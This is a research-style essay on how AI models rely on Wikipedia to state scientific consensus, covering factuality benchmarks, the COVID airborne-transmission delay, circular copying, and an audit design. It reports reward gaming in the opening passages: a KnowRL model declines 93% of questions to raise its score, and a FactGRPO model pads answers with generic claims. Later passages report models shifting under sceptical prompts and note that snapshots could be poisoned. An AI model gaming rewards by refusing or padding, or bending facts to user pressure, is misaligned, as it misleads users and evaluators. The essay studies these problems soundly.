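Refusals can distort a score as well. KnowRL gives a model 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns 3p − 1 points on average, so declining earns more whenever p is below two-thirds. Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 difficult questions. Its reported accuracy, which excludes refusals, was 5.7%, up from 2.0% for the base model. But it declined 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and gave two correct answers instead of nine. FActScore also leaves refusals out of its average, so a model's score there could also rise while it gives fewer correct answers.

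FactGRPO encourages padding because its reward counts any claim that the web supports and adds only a small bonus for relevance. When asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model generated a disclaimer that it had no information, followed by a description of what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. Most of it would probably have failed a check against Suarez's own Wikipedia article, which is one advantage of a narrow reference.

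### Names and dates, but seldom consensus

None of these scores was designed to measure whether a model conveys how much experts agree. FEVER's annotators wrote claims about single facts and excluded claims that were too vague. *LLMpedia* instructs its extraction model to avoid opinion and hedging. Min and colleagues say their method doesn't apply when facts are nuanced, open-ended or debatable, as they are in many questions about scientific consensus.

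Splitting an answer into claims can remove the words that show how strong the evidence is. One answer might say "one small trial suggests that the remedy relieves pain" and another "reviews agree that the remedy relieves pain". An extraction model that drops this wording could reduce both to "the remedy relieves pain". Wikipedia would then support both answers or neither, although they describe very different evidence.

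A checker can accept an understatement even if the claim's wording is preserved. If it uses Wikipedia's article on vaccines and autism, it should accept "most scientists think that vaccines do not cause autism". It may also accept "some scientists think that vaccines do not cause autism", which is literally true because nearly all scientists think so, but creates false balance by implying that many disagree.

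Equal weighting makes these failures hard to see. If 19 of the 20 claims in an answer about a vaccine give correct names, dates and doses, but the other wrongly says that experts are divided, the answer scores 95%. Factual precision also doesn't measure omissions, so an answer that leaves out an important qualification can still score 100%.

Checking claims can sometimes reveal that a model has left out an attribution. In the sample of 30 claims from Perplexity, annotators had rejected five because the system presented an opinion as fact. One was a journalist's tribute to the actor Chadwick Boseman, which Perplexity had copied from Wikipedia without mentioning the journalist. The annotators were human, however, and a program that only looks for matching text might have accepted the sentence.

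Wang and colleagues come closest to testing balance. Some of their 39 writing criteria concern neutrality, and a model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) rates whether the agent's article or Wikipedia's is better on each one. A system based on GPT-5 scored 54.2% on neutrality, meaning that Gemini rated it above Wikipedia slightly more than half the time. But these are one model's ratings of the writing, and few of the 100 subjects are likely to involve a scientific dispute.

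Min and colleagues suggest that researchers could check scientific claims against a collection of papers instead of Wikipedia. They could then check findings that no encyclopedia has covered. But the method's third assumption is that its sources don't contradict one another, and papers often do. A program could also find support for a fringe claim in a single study. Researchers would first have to decide how much weight to give each paper, as Wikipedia's editors do under MEDRS.

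## What a model inherits when it copies Wikipedia's judgments

A developer who uses Wikipedia as a reference relies on its editors to weigh papers, so the model inherits both their good judgments and their mistakes. An article can be out of date, or the model can end up without the discussion that explained the article's wording. Copies of one judgment can look like independent judgments, and a language model may have written some of Wikipedia's text.

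### Delay

Wikipedia editors are not allowed to predict changes in expert opinion, so an article will lag behind the evidence if experts are slow to change their minds, or if the bodies that speak for them are slow to announce the change. A model trained on the outdated article then retains the old version until its developers train a new model.

The spread of COVID-19 is a well-documented example. Early in 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) held that the virus travelled in fairly large droplets, which fall to the ground within about a metre. Other scientists argued that people also caught it by breathing in aerosols, tiny particles that can hang in the air and drift across a room. The disagreement affected what people should do, because distance and clean surfaces help against droplets, while ventilation and better masks help against aerosols.

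*Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a timeline of WHO statements, shows how slowly the agency changed its views. The table adds two changes by the CDC.

| Date | What the agency told the public |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | WHO: COVID-19 is not airborne |
| 9 July 2020 | WHO: short-range aerosol transmission in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out" |
| 5 October 2020 | CDC: the virus can sometimes infect people more than six feet away |
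| 20 October 2020 | WHO: aerosol transmission can occur in specific settings, such as restaurants and choir practices |
| 30 April 2021 | WHO: aerosols can stay suspended or travel more than a metre |
| 7 May 2021 | CDC: inhalation comes first in a list of three main routes |
| 23 December 2021 | WHO uses the word "airborne" for the spread of the virus |

Some of these changes were easy to miss. In September 2020, the CDC posted guidance on airborne transmission and then withdrew it as a draft posted in error, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *CDC says coronavirus can spread indoors in air beyond six feet* (2020). An earlier version of the CDC's *Scientific Brief* named exposure to "respiratory droplets" as the main mode of infection. The version of 7 May 2021 changed this to "respiratory fluids", a category that includes aerosols. The WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19): How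 is it transmitted?* (2021) introduced "airborne" only in parentheses, as another name for aerosol transmission.

Wikipedia's wording followed the agencies fairly closely. In mid-2020, the lead of its pandemic article said that droplets usually fell to the ground or onto surfaces instead of travelling long distances through the air. By early May 2021, it said that the virus spread mainly through close contact and small droplets, and that airborne transmission "can also occur" in enclosed spaces with poor ventilation. The CDC had acknowledged roughly the same thing in October 2020.

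Wikipedia's *Talk:COVID-19 pandemic/Archive 44* (2021) records the next change. On 8 May, the day after the CDC's update, an editor complained that the lead made airborne transmission sound like a mere possibility. The same editor later warned that readers might disinfect surfaces and keep their distance in an unventilated room, and believe they were safer there than at a crowded outdoor restaurant. Also on 8 May, an anonymous editor proposed a new version that put breathing contaminated air first, citing the new CDC and WHO pages. This editor wrote that the agencies were finally stating what had been "bleedingly obvious the whole time". By the following evening, an experienced editor had agreed that the new wording was an improvement.

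Editors then spent weeks arguing over the details. A request for comment opened on 11 May and grew to half a dozen options. Some editors wanted to emphasise inhalation and call infection from surfaces uncommon. One insisted on also naming the eyes, because "eyes don't breathe". On 25 May, this editor restored an older version that began with close contact. Two days later, the lead again said that people catch the virus by breathing contaminated air. A model trained on the 25 May version would have learned something different about the main route of infection from one trained on the 27 May version, although no agency had changed its position in between.

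So the editors lost days or weeks, but the agencies caused most of the delay. In July 2020, 239 experts from 32 countries appealed to health authorities to recognise airborne spread. In *Covid-19*, a BMJ news report, Dyer quotes their claim that studies had shown "beyond any reasonable doubt" that airborne droplets could pose a risk more than two metres away. After that appeal, the WHO took almost ten months to say that aerosols could travel more than a metre, and over seventeen months to use the word "airborne".

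Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021), in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, blame the structure of the field. Specialists in hospital infection control dominated the committees that advised governments. These committees excluded aerosol researchers, who were mostly chemists and engineers, and treated their methods as weak. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* traces the error to 1910. Public health experts had long taken easy infection at close range as proof that droplets spread a disease, and they took 70 years to recognise measles and chickenpox as airborne. But aerosols also infect people most easily at close range, since they are most concentrated near the person exhaling them.

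Greenhalgh and her co-authors had already argued for airborne spread in the scientific debate, so they were not neutral observers. They chose which documents to analyse by what each added to the story. They also acknowledge that some scientists still rejected the airborne theory in autumn 2021. It is therefore hard to say when the consensus changed, and an agency's web page is only a proxy for it.

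The case also shows a weakness in the fringe-theory guideline's advice to judge a view against the whole surrounding field. In 2020, an editor who took that field to be infectious disease medicine would have found the airborne theory marginal, while one who included aerosol physics might have found a serious dispute.

The usual reply is that waiting also keeps mistakes out. Editors of the same article, in the month they revised the text on transmission, rejected a newspaper story about a study supposedly proving that the virus came from a laboratory, because they found that the journal named in the story had not published the study. If editors had been free to back the 239 experts in July 2020 because they found them convincing, they would have been equally free to back that study. The rules also allowed editors to report the experts' appeal with attribution while they waited to state its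 claim as fact.

For a model, that reply explains only part of the delay. Editors changed the article soon after the agencies changed their pages, but a model trained on the April 2021 text could have repeated it for years. Olmo 3, for example, was released in 2025 and trained on a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Retrieval shortens the delay only if somebody maintains the article. In May 2026, Wikipedia's main article about COVID-19 was tagged as needing an update, partly because it still presented some questions from the early 2020s as open although researchers had since addressed them.

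### Lost context

Anyone who read the pandemic article on 27 May 2021 could have opened the talk page and found editors arguing about its sentence on how COVID-19 spreads. The discussion included a CDC statement that the relative contributions of inhaling the virus and of getting it on the eyes, nose or mouth "remain unquantified". A chatbot that answered "COVID-19 spreads when people breathe contaminated air" would have been right, but its user couldn't have known from that answer that editors were disputing the emphasis, or that the CDC, the source of the claim, had declined to rank two of the routes.

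Editors can also easily mistake the archive that stores a paper for the institution that produced it. On the same talk page, during an argument about the virus's origin, one editor cited a paper as a source from the US National Institutes of Health. Within an hour, another replied that it was an essay by two authors who weren't virologists. A third added that the agency's online archive merely stored a copy, as a library would. A model that receives a passage with the agency's web address could make the same mistake, with nobody in the conversation to correct it.

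Fewer people now see this surrounding material. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that human traffic to Wikipedia has dropped 8% while visits by AI bots have grown. Jimmy Wales called the drop "meaningful" but "not a disaster", since the site depends on donations. The drop may still affect accuracy, because readers who notice an error on Wikipedia sometimes fix it, and people who get the same information from a chatbot can't edit the article there.

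It is fairer, though, to compare chatbots with ordinary Wikipedia readers than with ideal ones, and most ordinary readers probably read the lead and leave. An assistant that can search the web could fetch the talk page, an older version and the cited review in a few seconds, which is more checking than most people would do. Developers can therefore avoid much of this loss of context if they are willing to pay for the extra reading. A model that answers from memory can't recover the context, because its training text usually didn't link a sentence to the argument behind it.

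### When agreement comes from copying

A model's answer that a scientific question is settled may match its training text, a web page it retrieves and a benchmark's answer key. If all three came from one Wikipedia article, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the article alone.

Probability theory shows how much difference this makes. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

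new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A source might call 90% of settled questions settled, but also 10% of unsettled ones. Its likelihood ratio is then 90/10, or 9. Someone who starts with even odds that a question is settled, and then sees the source call it settled, should raise the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. The table shows what happens when a second source agrees.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability that the question is settled |
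|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One source | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| A second, independent source, equally reliable | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| A copy of the first source instead | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| A source that copies the first half the time | 15.5 to 1 | 94% |

The copy would match the first source whether or not the question was settled, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence.

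Many real sources are more like the one in the last row, which copies the first source half the time and otherwise checks independently, as reliably as the first source did. If the question is settled, the two agree 95% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9). If it isn't, they agree 55% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). The second source's likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7 instead of 9.

The mistake grows with the number of copies. Someone who treated the model's memory, the web page and the answer key as independent would calculate odds of 729 to 1 in favor of the judgment, or one chance in 730 that it is wrong. If all three are copies of Wikipedia's judgment, the chance that it is wrong is still one in ten.

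Shared mistakes, such as the Wikipedia typo that Grokipedia reproduced, are among the best signs of copying, because two independent writers would be unlikely to make the same one. Correct sentences are weaker evidence of it, since independent writers should also agree on the facts.

Expert bodies can also depend on one another. Greenhalgh and colleagues describe how the WHO adopted the droplet theory early, and how policymakers in the UK and Canada then relied on its guidance. In 2020 a reader would have found several authorities in agreement, but they were repeating much the same judgment. Japan's authorities accepted airborne spread early and acted on it. A separate assessment of the evidence was worth more than another authority's agreement with the WHO.

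Wikipedia can still be a strong source. If an article summarises five reviews by separate teams, its likelihood ratio may be far above the invented figure of 9. Looking up an article the model learned in training is also useful for checking the model's recall and finding later edits, but it doesn't provide a second opinion on the science.

### AI-written text that returns to Wikipedia

Copying can also be circular. A model learns a claim from Wikipedia and restates it in slightly more confident wording, which ends up on a website. If a Wikipedia editor then cites that website, or pastes a chatbot's summary into an article, the next model learns the more confident version. Grokipedia's citations of conversations with Grok already form a loop of this kind.

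There is plenty of material for such loops. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages that a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9 to 24.4%), and that the share is growing faster each year. The estimate allows for errors by the detection software, whose uncorrected results were substantially higher for the years before chatbots were common. But it covers the whole public web, including shops and spam. Wikipedia's editors cite a small and unusual selection of pages, so the share among their sources could be very different.

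There is less evidence about Wikipedia's own text. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) used two AI-text detectors, set to flag only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. They flagged more than 5% of newly created English articles. Subtracting the expected false alarms leaves roughly 4%. The figure is two years old and covers only new articles, which few people read. It doesn't measure how much AI-written text has entered established articles on vaccines or climate change.

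Automated writing on Wikipedia is much older than chatbots. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) recounts that the site's first bot created articles from US census results. More than half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions are automatically generated, and one user generated over a million articles of disputed quality in Egyptian Arabic. A program that puts census figures into a fixed sentence can spread one mistake across thousands of pages, but unlike a language model, it can't invent a scientific consensus.

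In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors let administrators delete a page without the usual discussion if it showed clear signs that nobody had checked a language model's output, such as references to works that don't exist. In November they adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. In March 2026 they banned using the models to generate or rewrite article text, with exceptions for copyediting one's own writing and for translation. Jimmy Wales told AFP in June that AI isn't trustworthy enough to edit directly, though it could alert editors to news they would otherwise miss.

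Enforcing the ban is difficult. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) classifies the evidence people give when they flag text as AI-written, including on Wikipedia. Some of it is strong, such as unfilled placeholders left from a chatbot's reply. Other reasons concern style ("puffery", or too many words typical of AI), the person who added the text (a newcomer, for example), or just a feeling. An editor who used a model carefully could avoid nearly all of these signs. A fluent sentence that slightly overstates a consensus and cites a real review would be especially hard to catch. Newcomers who write stiffly, meanwhile, may be wrongly suspected.

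The best defence is that Wikipedia's sourcing rules don't depend on who wrote a sentence. A claim about a vaccine needs a good review behind it whether a person or a model typed the claim, and most AI-written web pages would fail MEDRS. That protection is weaker if a model helped to write the review, because editors don't check the research themselves. Models can also help with repairs, as Semnani and colleagues showed when they searched for contradictions within Wikipedia.

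### Should a model defer to Wikipedia anyway?

The argument for deference despite these weaknesses is that a model could easily do worse by reading the studies and judging for itself. Most challenges to a scientific consensus are wrong, and many are persuasive. A model that evaluates each one on its merits has to be very good at it to do better than a rule that follows the experts.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 challenges to a scientific consensus are correct. A model that always defers to the consensus is wrong about those 5. A model that judges for itself and is right 90% of the time, for correct and incorrect challenges alike, makes 10 mistakes. It would have to be right more than 95% of the time to do better than deferring. Models are improving quickly, which weakens this argument for deference but doesn't eliminate it. Users also need some way to know that a model has reached that level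 on the subject they are asking about.

The result changes if dismissing a correct challenge does ten times as much harm as accepting a false one. Deferring then causes 50 units of harm, while the model that judges for itself causes 14.5 (0.5 × 10 for correct challenges it dismisses, plus 9.5 for false ones it accepts). The harms may well be that uneven in a pandemic. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* makes this case about the WHO, which waited for sufficient evidence that the virus spread between people before it warned of a possible global epidemic. An independent panel concluded that the WHO should have told countries to assume the virus spread this way until evidence clearly showed otherwise.

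But that argument is about what to do, and a model can separate it from a report of what experts think. In August 2020, a model could have told a user that health agencies did not accept airborne transmission as a main route, that 239 experts disagreed, and that opening a window was sensible in the meantime. Greenhalgh and colleagues point out that many measures against aerosols cost more than handwashing, so the advice would have been harder to give to a school or hospital than to a family.

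This answer also shows why it helps to treat Wikipedia as one source among several. An assistant that relied only on the article's lead in mid-2020 would have described the agencies' position as undisputed. A reader asking about consensus would want to know that experts were divided. The appeal in a medical journal was good evidence of that, though it didn't prove the agencies wrong.

Using more sources brings back the risk of false balance, because almost any consensus has dissenters, and supporters of fringe ideas can collect signatures and publish papers too. An assistant would have to check how many dissenters there are, whether they work on the subject and whether independent researchers take them seriously. Wikipedia's editors already check these things, so a model that stops relying on Wikipedia still needs some version of its rules.

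A model that defers to Wikipedia also inherits any slant its editors have. In Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?*, Larry Sanger says that the left has come to dominate the site, which Jimmy Wales denies. Someone who wanted to mislead models could also insert a false claim just before a scheduled snapshot, which would preserve the claim even if editors removed it from the site minutes later.

An assistant can reasonably start by deferring to Wikipedia on what most experts think, especially about old, well-studied subjects such as homeopathy. Deferring is hardest to justify when evidence is arriving quickly, the relevant experts belong to more than one discipline, or a late answer could hurt people. The question of how COVID-19 spreads met all three conditions in 2020. In such cases, an assistant gains most from sources that reached their conclusions independently, such as a survey of specialists,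 a new review that Wikipedia's editors haven't yet cited, or a health authority that did its own assessment.

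## A procedure for using Wikipedia to say how settled a claim is

The six steps below combine Wikipedia's rules with research on its articles and on language models. They are a suggestion, and nobody has tested them as a whole. A person can follow them, and a developer could write most of them into an assistant's instructions. A checker has to start by stating the claim precisely, because an independent source can confirm or correct a Wikipedia article only if both address the same claim.

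1. Write out the exact claim, including the dose, the population and the date. "Fluoride lowers IQ" is too vague to check. "Drinking water with 0.7 milligrams of fluoride per litre in childhood lowers IQ" is specific enough, and adding a date shows which evidence the answer could have taken into account.
2. Read how the article words the claim, in the lead and in the section on the subject. Note whether editors state it as fact, attribute it, set it against what most specialists think or leave it out. Save the permanent address of that version.
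3. Open the sources behind the wording. Check that they support the sentence and that no journal has retracted them. Note whether they describe how many experts agree or only what the evidence shows.
4. Check how old the sources are and whether the article is stable. Recent mutual reverts, or important evidence newer than the newest source, are reasons to look further.
5. Compare the article with at least one independent indicator of consensus. A review that the article already cites may be excellent evidence, but it isn't a second opinion.
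6. State the degree of agreement and the basis for it, with a date.

In the last step, most claims can be described as "settled", "accepted by most experts", "divided" or "too early to say". "Settled" should require a plain statement in a stable article, sources that support it and an independent indicator that matches. If the article and the indicator conflict, the checker should report both, since averaging them would hide the disagreement, and find out which is newer and who assessed the evidence. If Wikipedia doesn't mention the claim and no indicator covers it, the answer is "too early to say" or "unknown", never "rejected".

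Few claims need the full procedure. A few minutes is enough to settle a bet about homeopathy, but someone writing advice for patients should open every source.

### Where to find an independent indicator

| Indicator | What it shows | Cost | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | What the studies of one question found, taken together | Quick to read, but often takes a year or more to produce | Seldom estimates how many experts agree |
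| Guideline body | What a panel of specialists advises | Usually free and easy to find | Advice also depends on costs, values and sometimes politics |
| IPCC-style assessment | How strong the evidence is and how far it agrees | Hundreds of scientists working for years | Most fields don't have one, and editions are years apart |
| Survey of experts | What individual scientists think | Thousands of invitations for one or two questions | Low response rates, and answers that change with the wording |
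| Extraction by language models | Which positions the papers in a field support | Computing, plus experts to check the results | Counts papers instead of people, and models misread some of them |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, produces the most useful kind of assessment for this purpose because its authors rate evidence and agreement separately. This lets a reader distinguish a finding with plenty of conflicting evidence from one with a little evidence that all points the same way. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which can make it more cautious than the underlying chapters.

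Extraction by language models is the newest indicator and the only one that could cover thousands of narrow questions cheaply. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared three AI tools with a published review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that can bring thunderstorms to north-western Europe. The tools helped to find and read articles but did not synthesise them effectively. The paper recommends treating an AI-written synthesis as a list of claims to verify, and checking whether older articles or some publishers' journals are missing. Such gaps could skew a count of how many papers support each side.

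Using several models helps. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), a single model's assessments of papers agreed with those of human reviewers at most 89.2% of the time, even after five runs. Spreading the runs across different models produced higher agreement. Researchers could send papers the models disagreed on to an expert, and when the models agreed with each other but not with the human reference data, the reference data was sometimes wrong. But models that learned from much of the same text can share an error, so agreement among three models is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate expert panels.

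### Eighteen thousand papers on superconductivity

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and physicists have argued for decades about why some of them do so at unusually high temperatures. In June 2026, Cheng, He and colleagues used a language model to map the argument in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*

They started with 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and experts refined the groups into nine proposed mechanisms. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then scored every paper from 0 to 5 on how strongly it supported each mechanism, guided by about 25 expert-labelled examples. About 30% of the papers (5,446) supported at least one mechanism, and those papers supported 1.8 mechanisms on average.

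The balance of support depended on the material and the period. The early papers mostly supported the standard explanation, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. After physicists discovered copper-oxide superconductors in the late 1980s, explanations based on magnetic fluctuations and strong interactions between electrons quickly gained support. The discovery of superconductivity in magnesium diboride in the early 2000s strengthened the case for vibrations. "Physicists agree on what causes superconductivity" could therefore be roughly right for one material but not another, or in 1980 but not in 1995. An article or a model that gives a single answer for all materials and periods has skipped the first step of the procedure.

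Cheng and colleagues also tried giving influential papers and newer techniques more weight. They adjusted each paper's score O with the formula:

O* = Z × O × C × (1/N) × Σ e^(−0.05(2026 − t))

C is the number of citations, N is the number of techniques the paper used, t is the year each technique appeared, and Z is a constant that keeps the scores on a common scale. A paper with 1,000 citations counts ten times as much as one with 100. A technique from 1986 counts about 14% (e^−2) as much as one from 2026.

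Adding the weights lowered measured support for the vibration theory even for superconducting elements such as lead, the textbook case for that theory. This is probably because highly cited papers with new techniques tend to explore unusual ideas, not because physicists have changed their minds about lead. A developer who used weighted scores like these might therefore mistake fashionable ideas for consensus.

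The unweighted scores stayed fairly stable when the researchers reworded the instructions or the abstracts for a sample of 50 papers. Switching models changed the scores most, and all the models they tried came from OpenAI. The software that grouped the abstracts used a ready-made model, BERTopic_Wikipedia, so even this indicator may not be fully independent of Wikipedia.

The team did not survey physicists to see whether the map matched their opinions. Its method also can't fully separate a paper's findings from its authors' interpretations, or distinguish approving citations from critical ones. It is better at showing which explanations compete, and for which materials, than at estimating what share of physicists accept each one. Cheng and colleagues mention that they struggled to reach full agreement even among themselves.

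### HIV and AIDS

The claim that HIV causes AIDS is about as settled as a medical claim can be, but the first step still improves it. A more exact version is that untreated HIV infection leads to AIDS in nearly everyone. A few people stay healthy for decades without treatment, and people who take effective drugs seldom develop AIDS. If the claim left out "untreated" and "nearly", a reader might take these cases as evidence against it.

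English Wikipedia states as fact that HIV causes AIDS and covers denial of it in a separate article. Many of the important sources are decades old, but their age isn't a weakness here. A source goes out of date when newer evidence conflicts with it, and scientists have little reason to keep reviewing a settled question.

One independent indicator is the Durban Declaration of 2000, in which more than 5,000 scientists and doctors affirmed that HIV causes AIDS. It would be weak evidence on its own, because signatories choose themselves and people who deny the link have collected signatures too. Treatment guidelines are better evidence, because health agencies around the world recommend drugs that attack the virus, and those drugs prevent the disease. A good answer would be: "This is settled. Untreated HIV infection causes AIDS, and treatment guidelines worldwide are based on that."

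### Fluoride and children's IQ

Whether fluoride in drinking water lowers children's IQ depends on the dose and possibly on the age at exposure. About 75% of Americans drink fluoridated water, which contains 0.7 milligrams of fluoride per litre, according to SAN's *Study finds no link between fluoride in drinking water and lower IQ*.

A checker who looked only for the highest-ranking source would find a 2025 review that linked fluoride to lower IQ. ScienceAlert's *No Evidence Fluoride In Drinking Water Harms IQ, Finds Decades-Long Study* explains that the link appeared at doses well above 0.7 milligrams per litre. Most of the review's studies came from China and India, none from the United States, and they did not control for other contaminants in the water. A Wikipedia sentence that accurately reported the link would still mislead readers about American tap water if it left out the dose.

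A 2026 study addressed the lower dose. Researchers matched the home addresses of 10,317 people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957 with historical records of fluoride in the local water. Some had drunk well water, and towns had started adding fluoride at different times, so the researchers could compare people with different exposures. Brown (2026) reports in *Tracking 10,317 members of Wisconsin's high school class of 1957* that those who grew up with fluoridated water scored no lower on IQ tests as teenagers, after accounting for family background. They also did no worse on tests of thinking between the ages of 53 and 80.

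The water supply is only a rough guide to how much fluoride someone consumed, since food and toothpaste contain it too. The study also can't show much about exposure before birth, because its participants were born around 1939 and no American city added fluoride to its water until 1945.

That gap matters because a study of more than 2,500 American children, funded by the National Institutes of Health, found an association between higher exposure to fluoride from public water during pregnancy and lower scores for fluid cognition, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. HealthDay's *Study Raises New Questions About Fluoride Exposure During Pregnancy* reports that the association was strongest in children under seven. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they examined exposure at different ages and used different tests.

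A checker could use health authorities as an independent indicator. Most of them consider fluoridation safe at the levels found in most US water, according to ScienceAlert. The checker should treat American federal agencies with more care than usual, because Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, wants to end fluoridation and has urged them to revisit their recommendations, SAN reports. If one of them changes its advice, the checker should find out whether specialists reassessed the evidence. The bans on fluoridation in Utah and Florida don't indicate what scientists think, because they were decided by legislators.

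A good answer as of December 2026 might read: "Most health authorities consider fluoridated water safe at the level used in the US, and a study of more than 10,000 Americans found no link between drinking it in childhood and IQ. A 2025 review found lower IQ at much higher doses, though many of the studies it covered were weak. The effect of exposure before birth is less certain." Dropping any of these three sentences would mislead some readers.

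### A result too new for the reviews

On 13 November 2026, Prada's *Does Fluoride in Drinking Water Actually Damage Your Brain?* covered a new study of almost 2,500 adults. The study looked back over decades of fluoride exposure and found no association with worse cognition. Three weeks later, reviewers could hardly have had time to assess it.

The exact claim is narrower than the headline question. The study concerns adults, so it can't settle whether fluoride affects children, and "no link" means the researchers didn't detect an effect, which doesn't prove there is none. Editors who follow MEDRS may well leave the study out until a review covers it, so its absence from a Wikipedia article would mean little.

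The best available comparison is the Wisconsin study, which also found no decline in older people. It is independent evidence about fluoride, but a second single study doesn't show how many specialists accept the conclusion. The answer should therefore describe only the evidence: "One new study of nearly 2,500 adults found no link, in line with an earlier American study. No review has yet assessed it."

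The same wording would suit a new randomised trial of a drug. Random assignment would make the result stronger, but it would still come from one trial. An assistant should also give the date of such an answer, because a review could change it within a year.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, requires that, on objective questions, the facts in an answer "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". In one example, a user assumes that the Earth is flat. The recommended reply acknowledges that some people believe this but adds that "the consensus among scientists is that the Earth is roughly a sphere". If the user insists, the model may decline to argue but shouldn't change its position. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises,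 according to its *Model Release Notes*.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. Its uncertainty should follow the evidence, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". In July 2020, this guidance would have allowed Claude to take airborne transmission of COVID-19 more seriously than the WHO did. It could also lead an overconfident model to dismiss a sound consensus, which is another reason to report what experts think separately from the model's own assessment.

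The constitution asks Claude to represent multiple perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". This condition matters because Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets a different standard for politics, where the company wants opposing viewpoints to get "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Applying that standard to the claim that vaccines cause autism would be false balance. Whether a city should add fluoride to its water is partly a political question, because people can weigh dental health against personal choice, but whether 0.7 milligrams per litre lowers a child's IQ is a scientific one.

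### Auditing a model

These documents describe what the companies want their models to do, and only testing can show whether the models do it. Auditors need to know beforehand how widely accepted each test claim is, so specialists first grade the claims by the percentage of their field that accepts them. A survey of the field is the best way to measure this. A small panel's estimate is easier to get, but the panel's members may all overlook the same things. Graders should be able to answer "too early to say", and the auditors should report those answers separately from rejections.

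The auditors then ask the model how far experts agree on each claim, using a neutral prompt and a leading one that either expresses doubt about a settled claim or treats an unsettled one as proven. The audit could borrow from Cheon's experiment on sceptical users, which used five wordings of each question so that one odd phrase couldn't decide the result. The experiment also included users who were concerned but not sceptical. The models hardly reacted to them, which showed that doubt, not emotion in general, was causing the changes. Longer conversations are also worth including, because Mistral, which was steady in single exchanges, became more assertive over five turns of growing pressure, while Qwen became less so.

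Next, people who haven't seen the grades or the prompts read each answer and estimate what percentage of experts accept the claim, going by the answer alone. A scale from 0 to 100 is better than a few broad categories, which were too coarse in Cheon's experiment.

Two rules turn these estimates into counts:

- An answer overclaims if it implies at least 15 percentage points more agreement than the experts' grade, or drops a condition such as the dose.
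- An answer shows false balance if at least 90% of experts accept the claim but the answer implies that 70% or fewer do.

The thresholds are a matter of judgment, so auditors should fix them before seeing any answers.

The table applies the rules to five claims. All the percentages are invented to show the scoring.

| Claim | Experts' grade | Neutral prompt | Leading prompt | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
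| Untreated HIV infection causes AIDS | 99% | 99% | 97% | No error |
| Vaccines do not cause autism | 98% | 97% | 65% | False balance with the leading prompt |
| Fluoride at 0.7 mg per litre in childhood does not lower IQ | 75% | 95% | 98% | Overclaiming with both prompts |
| Magnetic fluctuations cause superconductivity in copper oxides | 55% | 55% | 85% | Overclaiming with the leading prompt |
| Long-term exposure to fluoridated water does not impair adults' thinking | 60% | 60% | 70% | No error |

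The model overclaims in three of its six answers on the less settled claims and shows false balance in one of its four answers on the settled claims. It makes one error with neutral prompts and three with leading ones, so it would fail OpenAI's standard that a prompt's phrasing shouldn't change the facts in the answer.

The ten answers overstate agreement by only 4.7 points on average, but this average hides most of the error because the large understatement on vaccines cancels out much of the overstatement elsewhere. Training against only one kind of error could make the other worse. For example, a developer who penalised only false balance might produce a model that calls everything settled.

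About half the claims in an audit should be unsettled, including some from obscure fields that few Wikipedia editors watch. An audit limited to climate change, vaccines and evolution would rarely detect overclaiming, because an answer can't exceed 98% agreement by 15 points. The audit should also include many claims, because even if a model showed false balance on 10 of 100 settled ones, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

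To find out how much of an error comes from Wikipedia, the auditors can have people rate the relevant article in the same way as the answers. They then test the model with search switched off, with only that article, and with the whole web. Suppose 75% of experts agree with the fluoride claim, but the article implies that 95% do. If the model's answer rises from 75% to 95% when it receives the article, the article is the likely cause. If the article implies 75% and the model still answers 95%, the article is accurate and the developer needs to fix the model.
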